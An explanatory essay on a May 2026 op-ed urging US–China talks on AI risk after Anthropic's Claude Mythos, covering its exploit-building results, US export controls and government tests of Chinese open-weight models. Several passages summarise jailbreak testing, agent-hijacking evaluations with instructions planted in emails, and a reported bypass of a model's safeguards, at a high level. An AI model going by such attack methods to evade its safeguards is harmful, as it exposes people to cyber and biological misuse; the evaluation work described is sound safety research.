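# MacCarthy and Schonander's May 2026 Call for a US–China Dialogue on AI Risk After Claude Mythos

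## What the op-ed argued and when it appeared

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, argued that the United States and China should talk soon about the dangers they share from artificial intelligence, a step specialists had debated for years. Tech Policy Press published the op-ed on May 8, 2026, six days before Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing. The two countries lead the world in AI and compete hard over it, but they share some of its dangers because a criminal or terrorist can misuse a model from either country against people anywhere. Claude Mythos prompted the op-ed. Anthropic, an American company, had announced the model on April 7 and released it only to a small group of organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software.

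Tech Policy Press is a website that covers "issues at the intersection of tech and democracy", as its editor Hendrix (2026) wrote in *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*. Mark MacCarthy is at Georgetown University. Carl Schonander is a former US diplomat who has worked at the Software & Information Industry Association (a US trade body), Global Digital Finance (an industry group for digital assets) and Tencent (the Chinese internet company). Their piece is well under a thousand words, so it leaves much unexplained, including most of its vocabulary.

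### The terms

In the spring of 2026, Mythos was a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models in existence at the time. Anthropic keeps such models on servers it controls, so it can decide who may use them and cut off customers who misuse them. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control by publishing the model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone can then download, run and modify the model, and nobody can recall the copies. MacCarthy and Schonander call these models "open source".

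Safeguards are the training and filters that developers use to make a model refuse or block harmful requests, such as requests for help making a pathogen. Knight and Singer (2026) observed in *America and China Can Make AI Safer* that safeguards fail against determined and skilled attackers, and can also turn away a biodefence scientist with a legitimate question. Developers look for such failures through red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model behave harmfully or assist harm. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, counts red teaming among the most important ways companies find and fix problems before a wide release. Much of the worry in the op-ed is about non-state actors, meaning criminal, terrorist or other groups that do not act for a government.

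Diplomats distinguish official talks between governments (Track I) from unofficial meetings of scholars, former officials and other private experts (Track II). Track II participants can speak more freely, but they cannot commit their governments to anything. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) recount an unofficial trip to China in late April, just before the summit, on which they discussed the risk that humans lose control of AI systems. They went as researchers and policy practitioners, with no government mandate. In September, NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) described an informal network of such dialogues, run by think tanks and universities.

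### The week of publication

AI had been moving toward the summit agenda for about two weeks before the op-ed came out. The war with Iran had delayed the meeting until May, and expectations for it had been sinking. China Books Review's *Before parity* argues that Mythos gave it a renewed purpose. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that on April 24 a US Treasury official told reporters that AI would be on the agenda and that the two sides would discuss coordinating on AI safety and on threats from non-state actors.

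The Wall Street Journal published a more detailed report on Wednesday, May 6, which Mint republished as *US and China pursue guardrails to stop AI rivalry from spiralling*. It cited people familiar with the matter who said that Washington and Beijing were weighing official discussions on AI, which would be the first under the current Trump administration. The two governments had in mind recurring talks that could cover AI models that behave unexpectedly, autonomous military systems, and attacks by non-state actors using powerful open-source tools. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was leading the American side. Beijing had not yet named his counterpart, although its vice finance minister, Liao Min, had taken part in discussions about setting up the talks. Trump and Xi still had to decide whether AI would be on the formal agenda.

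Reuters relayed the story in *US China weigh launch of official discussions on AI* but said it could not immediately verify it. Reuters also noted that Trump had said earlier in the week he would remind Xi of the American lead in AI.

Chinese officials gave different public responses. Liu Pengyu, the spokesman of the Chinese embassy in Washington, told the Journal that China was ready to communicate about reducing AI risks. The next day, a Reuters correspondent asked the foreign ministry in Beijing who would lead for China. The ministry's spokesman, Lin Jian, neither confirmed nor denied the plan. He said that the two countries were in communication about Trump's visit but that he had "no information to offer at the moment" on the specific question, according to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on May 7, 2026* (2026). Geopolitechs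 treated the reporter's public question as significant because the two governments had held only one official AI dialogue, in Geneva in May 2024.

The idea was already under official consideration when the op-ed appeared on the Friday. MacCarthy and Schonander acknowledge this in their first paragraph, which mentions reports that AI might be on the agenda. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, as Xinhua's *China, US agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported on May 19, but nothing in the timing suggests that they got the idea from Tech Policy Press.

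The op-ed's view of the talks' purpose and participants differs somewhat from the plan described in the Journal. The Journal named Bessent and Liao, who both come from finance ministries, whereas MacCarthy and Schonander want government technical experts. The Journal's sources also included autonomous weapons among the possible subjects, while the op-ed's proposal concentrates on biological and chemical weapons and on cyberattacks by "bad actors".

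### The argument

Put in order, with the missing connections filled in, the case runs as follows.

1. **Mythos shows a danger.** The authors write that the model was "apparently a gamechanger". They do not describe its abilities. The evidence they offer is Washington's reaction: the administration was now considering a government review of new models before release.
2. **Experts in both countries already share a general view of the harms and the countermeasures.** The countermeasures they name are alignment techniques, which make AI agents do what people want, and control techniques, which keep agents inside safe environments and make systems harder to attack. They think it is in the American interest to turn this "very general" understanding into something more precise.
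3. **Chinese open-weight models add to the risk.** Their example is Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot. A recent evaluation found that it rejected requests for help with bioweapons less reliably than US models did.
4. **China may be ready to talk.** A Chinese technical committee had published updated guidance with a realistic account of the weaknesses of Chinese models. China had also regulated generative AI since 2023, and the Trump administration seemed to be leaning toward more intervention of its own, which would give the two sides something to compare.
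5. **Unofficial talks have continued while official ones have lapsed.** The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a Track II dialogue on AI and security since 2019. Tsinghua University's CISS, the centre that hosts the Chinese side, counts 14 rounds. The governments never followed up their Geneva meeting.
6. **Cold War rivals cooperated on technical matters.** The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on ways of verifying arms control, among them satellite monitoring and on-site inspection. The authors grant that the parallel is incomplete.
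7. **Therefore the two governments should start a dialogue of technical experts.** Its purpose would be a common understanding of AI's opportunities, harms and countermeasures, with no specific outcomes to negotiate. The experts might, for example, compare the best ways of red teaming models for help with biological or chemical weapons.

Some of these steps matter more to the conclusion than others. Mythos and the Chinese models are the reason for talking. The other premises concern whether talks could work, and some of them aren't essential. A reader who rejects the Cold War comparison entirely can still accept the conclusion. The argument depends more on China's readiness, because if Beijing sends people who want to discuss something else, there may be a meeting but not the dialogue MacCarthy and Schonander describe.

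The two dangers also differ. The alarm about Mythos, an American model under tight restrictions, concerned hacking, while the complaint about Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that anyone could download, concerned bioweapons. It is not obvious that we can learn much about the second danger from the first. The op-ed connects them through an unstated expectation that Chinese developers will soon have models as capable as Mythos, perhaps with open weights and weaker safeguards. Others said this outright, including Singer, who wrote five days later that Chinese models would "soon" have comparable capabilities and pose comparable risks. The argument needs something like that premise if Mythos is to be a reason for talking to China in particular.

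Much of the evidence comes from others, as is normal in an op-ed. The judgment that China is taking AI risks more seriously comes from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, and the finding about Kimi comes from an outside evaluation. For the content of the talks, MacCarthy and Schonander adopt a list by Kyle Chan, a China expert at Brookings: official channels of communication on AI risks, nonbinding safety guidelines, and limited sharing of information about misuse and safety incidents. They cite no study or person for their claim that experts already share a general understanding. The Cold War argument and the insistence on dialogue without negotiation are also their own.

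MacCarthy and Schonander credit S. Alex Yang and Angela Huyue Zhang with the point that a cyberattack on Chinese manufacturing would have global effects "similar to the COVID pandemic", but Yang and Zhang had made a narrower comparison. They likened a hypothetical attack that paralyses China's energy system and closes factories on a large scale to the lockdowns that shut Chinese factories for weeks, with shortages of medicines and industrial inputs and then rising prices. Their claim is about supply chains and is easier to defend than a comparison with the whole pandemic.

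### The "growing chorus"

MacCarthy and Schonander present themselves as joining others, and they name seven people:

- **Thomas Friedman**, a New York Times columnist, whom they credit with two calls for cooperation. He had predicted before Mythos, in *The one danger that should unite the US and China*, that AI would force the two countries to compete and cooperate at once. In May, in a column that the Oman Observer ran as *US, China have a common foe. It's not the USSR*, he wanted them to create guardrails together against malign uses of AI.
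- **Sebastian Mallaby**, a journalist and fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, who argued in the New York Times that US controls on chip exports to China had failed and that the two countries should strike an agreement on AI safety, as The Wire China summarised it.
- **Christina Knight and Scott Singer**, AI researchers (Singer is at Carnegie), who proposed in Foreign Affairs that the two sides share methods of testing and safeguarding models.
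- **David Meale**, formerly the second-ranking diplomat at the US embassy in Beijing, who wanted AI governance to be "a defining issue for the summit".
- **S. Alex Yang and Angela Huyue Zhang**, professors of management science at London Business School and of law at the University of Southern California, who wrote in *The global AI threat has arrived* (2026) that the risk should be at the top of the leaders' agenda.

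All of them want the United States and China to deal with each other over AI, but they want different things from it. Mallaby wants an agreement, and Yang and Zhang speak of bringing both countries "to the negotiating table". MacCarthy and Schonander explicitly do not want to negotiate outcomes, so they can cite these writers on the urgency of the matter but not really for the remedy they propose. Knight and Singer come closest to that remedy with a narrow conversation about technique, but they would bring in experts close to government, while the op-ed asks for experts from within it.

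Not all of the calls for talks were responses to Mythos. Foreign Affairs published Knight and Singer's essay on April 7, the day Anthropic announced the model, and they do not mention it. They argue from older evidence about Chinese models and from the general point that misuse crosses borders. This arguably helps MacCarthy and Schonander, because the case for talks then does not depend on one company's product.

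It is unclear how much the chorus calling for talks was growing. NonZero Newsletter, which favours cooperation, complained that the calls prompted by Mythos had come mainly from "old timers" such as Friedman, The Economist and the newsletter's own author, and that younger foreign-policy specialists seemed uninterested. Some people who took the danger just as seriously drew a different conclusion. In the Financial Times' *China's own Mythos is coming*, a former National Security Council official argued that the United States needed to block Chinese access to the most advanced technology. One can hold that view and still favour talks. Singer, for example, wanted a dialogue on extreme risks but rejected any deal that would trade chips for safety commitments. The op-ed does not mention export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander addressed them in July in a longer piece for Brookings, *How the US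 and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), which advised both governments to keep them out of the talks.

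## Why Claude Mythos was the reason given for talks

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, it said it did not plan to release the model to the public. In a few weeks of testing, this general-purpose model had found thousands of serious software flaws that the developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years, and another in a line of video-processing code that automated tools had run five million times without catching it.

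Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to organisations that maintain widely used software, rather than selling access, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. The eleven launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. On June 2 it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

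Anthropic did not train Mythos specifically to hack. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, who tested the model for the company, attribute its hacking ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy (*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, 2026). Developers in both China and the United States should therefore expect something similar as their models get better at programming. Carlini and colleagues also report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos to look for a serious flaw overnight and woke up to a complete, working exploit. A criminal with little expertise could presumably do the same.

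### How large the jump was

A cyberattacker has to find a weakness (a vulnerability) and then build something that takes advantage of it (an exploit). Anthropic claimed that Mythos was a major advance in both, but the evidence is much better for building exploits.

Carlini and colleagues tested how often Mythos and an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, could turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits. Opus 4.6 had found the flaws, which have all since been repaired. It had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos succeeded 181 times. In a broader test on about a thousand open-source projects, they graded the worst crash each model could cause from one to five, where five means taking full control of what the program does. The highest level Opus 4.6 reached was three, which it did once. Mythos reached level five on ten programs, all fully up to date.

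Anthropic reported these results about its own product, and in April outsiders could not check most of them. More than 99 percent of the flaws were still unrepaired, so Anthropic withheld the details. For some flaws, it published cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that would let it prove later that it had known about them. It also hired outside contractors to review 198 of the model's reports, and they agreed with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of cases.

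The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's AI testing body, ran its own tests and reported them in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete exercises at that level before April 2025. UK AISI also simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, which it thinks would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, in three of ten attempts, and it completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. However, the network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network,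 but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

UK AISI reported two further results soon afterwards in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. A newer version of Mythos finished the same simulation in six of ten attempts and completed a second one that no earlier model had completed. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first simulation in three of ten attempts, matching the original Mythos result. In February, UK AISI had estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Both new models exceeded that trend, but UK AISI did not know whether they had started a faster one.

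Sceptics pointed to GPT-5.5 as a sign that Anthropic was exaggerating. In June the research group Epoch AI collected all the public evidence it could find for *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit-building, into a single index. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI attributed part of the disagreement to the use of an early version of Mythos in some of the comparisons that made the two models look equal.

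Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos was a practical advance in finding flaws. In April, 21 notable organisations recorded 142 percent more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline, and in May they recorded 262 percent more. But Glasswing had paid for an enormous search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, had reportedly run several other AI scanners over their code before Mythos scanned it. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage in finding flaws probably lies in fewer false alarms overall and better identification of which flaws matter. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Schneier calls it "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models, and he objects that Anthropic asks for trust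 while withholding the details.

This criticism weakens the case for restricting Mythos less than it might seem to. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, explain that Anthropic worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks, which is where Epoch AI found the clear jump. It is less clear that the jump was a "gamechanger", as the op-ed calls it. If Mythos was seven months ahead of trend in April, ordinary progress would have produced a similar model by about November, and the case for talks would probably have come up within the year anyway.

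### How Washington responded

The Trump administration had shown little interest in AI safety before April. Julian Gewirtz, a former senior director for China at the National Security Council, recalled in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Vice President JD Vance and other senior officials had openly mocked the idea. He credits Mythos with changing the administration's attitude. Officials similarly told the Los Angeles Times in the week of the summit that alarm over the model in both capitals had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel for AI.

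The White House began to consider reviewing new models before their release. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) relayed a New York Times report of May 4 that an executive order might put several agencies in charge of safety testing. An Axios source said that a related framework, under which the Pentagon would lead the testing of AI for government use, had been in the works before Mythos came out, so these plans cannot all be attributed to Mythos. On May 6, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said that companies should release future models only after they had been proven safe, "just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). MacCarthy and Schonander mentioned this review requirement on May 8 as a sign of how much had changed because of Mythos.

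No such requirement followed. In late May the White House abruptly postponed a draft order after inviting top AI executives to the signing, and on June 2 Trump signed a nearly identical one, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). Under the text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models have strong enough cyber abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and one clause states that the order does not authorize mandatory licensing. The May draft had allowed up to 90 days, as BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes, and some in the industry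 had wanted 14. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, wrote in *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* that the result suggested Mythos had done "very little" to change the administration's overall approach.

Within two weeks the government took a far more drastic step and restricted foreign access to Anthropic's newest models. On June 9 Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards that went only to trusted Glasswing partners. On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either one. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the rule covered foreigners inside the United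 States and even Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as an unprecedented use of export control law because it targeted the mere use of a model.

A report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards, triggered the order. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. It objected that this bypass was narrow, and that applying the same standard to everyone would halt new releases across the industry. It later tested other models on the same material, and all of them could reproduce the one exploit in Amazon's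 report. They included Kimi K2.7, a later version of the Chinese model that MacCarthy and Schonander single out as unsafe. If those tests are right, the order denied foreigners a capability they could already get from a Chinese company.

On June 26 the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it withdrew the controls altogether. Accounts of this last step differ. MacCarthy and Schonander wrote in July that Washington had lifted the restrictions on Fable but still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* report that the controls on both models ended on the same day. The likely explanation is that the legal restriction had ended but access to Mythos 5 remained limited in practice, since Anthropic was still working with the government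 on which other partners, including foreign ones, could regain access. Lutnick said his department had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove 2026, in Fortune). Anthropic blocked the technique Amazon had found and promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards.

MacCarthy and Schonander called the episode a "debacle" and a setback for stable AI governance, although they thought the June 2 order at least gave the administration something to bring to a dialogue. By the end of June, the shift toward regulation that their op-ed had expected had produced only a voluntary framework and an improvised ban that had since ended, which left the administration little to present to a Chinese delegation.

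### From an American model to talks with China

Mythos looked like a domestic problem, since an American company had built the model, controlled who could use it and was discussing it with the US government. The op-ed moves from this to talks with Beijing in a single sentence. That step assumes, without saying so, that Chinese developers will soon have such models. It also relies on the belief that an attack on China using one would hurt Americans too.

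Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of the same class within six to twelve months, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards against misuse. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, said the consensus was that Chinese labs would have one in six to eighteen months. He added that Beijing had reason to worry because the rest of the world might have repaired its software by then, leaving China with the most vulnerabilities for criminals to exploit.

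Yang and Zhang argue that Americans would suffer from an attack on China. According to a summary by Zhang's institute, their essay starts from the claim that attackers are gaining the advantage because defence depends on people and organisations, which are slow. Glasswing's figures support this. By May 22 Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had repaired 75 of them. Many of the reports were recent, so the proportion was bound to rise, but some maintainers had asked the company to slow down, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Americans buy what Chinese factories make, so a shutdown like the one Yang and Zhang imagine gives Washington a selfish reason to care about Chinese cyber defences. Yang and Zhang call the prospect "mutual assured economic disruption" and think it should give both governments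 a strong incentive to negotiate.

The phrase echoes nuclear deterrence, which may mislead here. Fear of economic disruption can restrain a government that has an economy to lose, but it won't restrain a ransomware gang. The argument does establish that the two governments have a common interest in stopping third parties, which is enough for the op-ed's case, but it fits the op-ed's remedy less well. If the worry is a shutdown of Chinese industry, the obvious response is to help China find and repair flaws in its software. Discussing how to test models for help with bioweapons would not do that. China gets some of this help anyway, because a repair to Linux or a web browser protects Chinese users once they install it, but software that only Chinese organisations use would not benefit.

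Gewirtz makes an argument for talks that does not depend on trade. He takes Mythos to show that as American and Chinese models become more capable, vulnerability, danger and the scope for misuse grow too. Some people in both countries, he says, had "fantasized" about becoming so dominant that safety would matter less. If he is right, neither country can escape the problem by becoming dominant. Carlini and colleagues would agree only in part. They expect powerful models to favour defenders eventually, because developers will use them to fix code before release, but they think the transition may be "tumultuous". Gewirtz's argument is therefore strongest for the next few years, which is a reason to hold the talks soon.

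### The case for defence and secrecy

Someone could accept everything so far and still conclude that the United States should repair its own systems and tell China nothing. Anthropic's April announcement leaned toward this view, describing the new cyber capabilities as another reason why the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI. According to Yang and Zhang, Treasury Secretary Bessent, who later spoke for the administration on the dialogue, had praised Mythos as a breakthrough that could help preserve the American lead. Aalok Mehta of CSIS told the Los Angeles Times that "almost no" American policymakers supported formal discussions with China on AI governance, because they saw a winner-takes-all race.

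Former officials also worried about bargaining with China. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, wanted the administration to enter talks with "clear-eyed expectations" tied to American interests. The Los Angeles Times reported his warning alongside a pattern in earlier negotiations, in which Beijing had pleaded that it was behind and come away with concessions. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the Chinese were distrustful too, and tend to regard any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

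Project Glasswing withheld Mythos from China. It included no Chinese institutions, and MacCarthy and Schonander recounted in July that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to the model. They did not ask him to reconsider, and they wanted access kept out of the talks. The June export order went further, shutting out allies as well as China.

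One reply is that secrecy about an American model gives no protection against a Chinese one, and Singer expects Chinese models to catch up soon. China Books Review treats the American lead as the reason to talk early, because the United States has only a narrow window to shape norms before China catches up. Sheehan said on ChinaTalk that Chinese labs test their models for extreme risks far less thoroughly than American labs do, and that better Chinese testing would make Americans safer even if China did it entirely for its own reasons.

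These replies are convincing because the op-ed calls for so little. The model itself and unrepaired flaws should stay secret, and nobody in this debate proposes giving either to Beijing. Governments can restrict a model and still compare methods for testing one, although MacCarthy, writing alone before the Shanghai AI conference in July, treated "safety and cooperation" and "security and confrontation" as a choice between two policies.

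Sharing testing methods also carries some risk. Sheehan concedes that learning how to test a model for a dangerous skill can indirectly help a developer build that skill, and specialists disagree about how much is safe to share. Singer wants each side to withhold the prompts it uses to draw out sensitive information, along with any specialised knowledge it feeds into models in fields such as biology. He also wants American officials to work with the AI companies so that they don't give away secrets by accident. It may be hardest to set limits on sharing for hacking, because an exercise that tests whether a model can break into a network is also useful for training a model to do it.

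## Whether Chinese open-weight models are riskier

MacCarthy and Schonander claim that China's open models are riskier than American ones. Their only example is Kimi K2.5, which was less reliable at refusing requests for help with bioweapons. They do not say how large the difference was or which US models did better.

Whether Chinese open-weight models look riskier depends partly on which American models they are compared with. The leading American models are closed, so their developers can keep filtering inputs and outputs. An evaluation that compared an open Chinese model with closed American ones would reflect the difference between open and closed models at least as much as the difference between the two countries. Since the op-ed's claim is about open models, the fair comparison is with an American open-weight model of about the same ability.

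A model could be riskier because it can do more damage, because it is more likely to help people who want to do damage, or because its developer can no longer correct or withdraw it. The op-ed's example concerns only the second of these. Government testers published evidence on all three in the summer of 2026, but most of it is about hacking and very little is about biology.

### What CAISI found in GLM-5.2

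The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government body that tests AI models. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that the Beijing company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, released in June. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at the time.

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, as a private user with enough hardware could. To measure what the models could do, it used versions of the American models without system-level safeguards (the filters a developer runs around a model), because refusals would have hidden some of their ability. To measure safeguards, it tested the American models as the public gets them, with the filters on. GLM-5.2 had only the refusals that Z.ai had trained into it, since a downloaded copy runs without filters unless the user adds them.

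The main hacking test was ExploitBench. It gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, with the patch for each, and scores how powerful an exploit the model can build. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent and Mythos Preview 57.2 percent. Two American models already on general sale, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored about 40 percent. Overall, CAISI rated GLM-5.2's hacking ability equal to that of Claude Opus 4.6, the February model that Mythos had easily beaten at building Firefox exploits.

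GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking requests that CAISI gave it. Its refusals held up fairly well when the testers added publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, in which the model works as an agent and builds an exploit over as many as 300 turns. Its refusals seem to depend more on the stated purpose of a request than on the work itself. Any developer would find it hard to separate malicious work from legitimate work, because security researchers build exploits too.

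The biology test is the closest to the op-ed's example. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, though less often than the other Chinese models in the test. This suggests that the weakness MacCarthy and Schonander saw in Kimi K2.5 was not unique to Moonshot. However, CAISI scored compliance and detail, not accuracy, so a fluent but useless answer would still count against a model. The American models were versions of Claude Opus and GPT-5.5, all closed and with their filters on. The test therefore shows what a person would get from each product, but not whether Chinese developers are worse at training refusals than an American company that publishes its weights.

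GLM-5.2 did well on tests of agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email or document that an AI agent will read. None of 31 publicly available attacks succeeded. CAISI then used an automated system to search for new attacks, and GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than the other open-weight models, though not as long as the closed American ones. A company choosing an agent to read its email might reasonably consider GLM-5.2 the safest of the open-weight models tested. The op-ed is about a different danger, and how safe a model is relative to others can depend on which danger is considered.

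### What two governments found in Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 as an online service on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. British and American testers examined it in between. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but far behind the best American models. The table gives the main results, including the ExploitBench averages as reported in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

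| | ExploitBench score | Flaws exploited to run any code | Average progress in a 32-step network attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading US models | 76.2% | 20 of 41 | 28.5 steps |
| Kimi K3 | 32.2% | 0 of 41 | 17 steps |
| GLM-5.2 | 24.4% | 0 of 41 | 11 steps |

(GLM-5.2 scored slightly higher here than in CAISI's own report two weeks earlier, so it is better not to mix numbers from the two.)

The network attack is the simulation UK AISI used on Mythos in the spring. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it in six or seven. From that one success, UK AISI and CAISI concluded that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once given access, though the simulation still had no active defenders. Kimi K3's average of 17 steps is close to Opus 4.6's 16, which again puts a Chinese open-weight model about where the American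 frontier was in February.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build exploits or attack the network. The joint test by UK AISI and CAISI does not show that American models would have refused, because the testers had switched off those models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability. The test was also preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 limited what the testers could run, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone. Irregular, a private security company, reached a similar view of the model's progress. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes Kimi K3 as substantially more reliable over long sessions than earlier open-weight models, although some of its vulnerability research still led to no proven attack.

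Kimi K3 did very well on general benchmarks but was weaker at hacking. The Decoder suggests this is because Moonshot trained it on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable, as Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had alleged. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would have contained little about hacking. If that is right, American safeguards made a Chinese model less dangerous, but the explanation depends on an accusation and nobody has tested it.

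All of these evaluators have a stake in the US–China rivalry or an ally that does. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which imposed the June export controls on Anthropic, and its earlier report on another Moonshot model also measured how often the model repeated Chinese Communist Party talking points. A reader in Beijing might discount the results. However, CAISI did publish findings favorable to GLM-5.2, and Carnegie Mellon University developed ExploitBench as a public benchmark, so a Chinese laboratory could repeat that test. The tests of whether models refuse hacking and biology requests bear most directly on the op-ed's claim, but they are private and therefore the hardest for a Chinese expert to check.

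### How far behind the open models are

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag between open and closed models at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. UK AISI gave the models 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular hacking skill. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, from another Chinese company, about as well as a closed model from five months earlier. The gap was wider in simulated network attacks, at nearly seven months for GLM-5.2 and more for DeepSeek V4-Pro. UK AISI trusts the simulations less because it has only a few of them. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it did not try to tune them for the tests.

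The Chinese models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full run of the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

In July, UK AISI did not know whether open models would repeat Mythos's jump. A partial answer came by September, after Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported for Anthropic that GLM-5.3, like Mythos, could build complete exploits on its own. According to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, GLM-5.3 did so in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56. On this test, Z.ai had caught up in about four months, sooner than the six to twelve months Anthropic had predicted.

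Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in showing that open release is dangerous. But CAISI had assessed GLM-5.3 earlier in September and also considered it the most capable open-weight model at hacking. So the op-ed's unstated assumption that China would soon have something like Mythos was largely correct, at least for building exploits.

In some kinds of work there may be no lag. A Security, an Israeli company, built test websites with hidden flaws and had seven models search for them. As Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reported in November, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 percent of the flaws on every run, and no closed model did better. The comparison included models from Google, xAI and OpenAI but none from Anthropic, and every model worked inside A Security's system of four agents. The test therefore provides little evidence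 about the strongest American models.

### Which of the risks are Chinese

The American models were more capable in both government evaluations, so by capability alone they would be riskier. But a criminal can use only the capability he has access to. Anthropic restricts Mythos and monitors how its customers use it, while nobody monitors the use of a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2. The weaker model may therefore be more useful for crime. CAISI's scores for American models with their safeguards off also overstate what an ordinary customer, who has to use them with safeguards on, could do.

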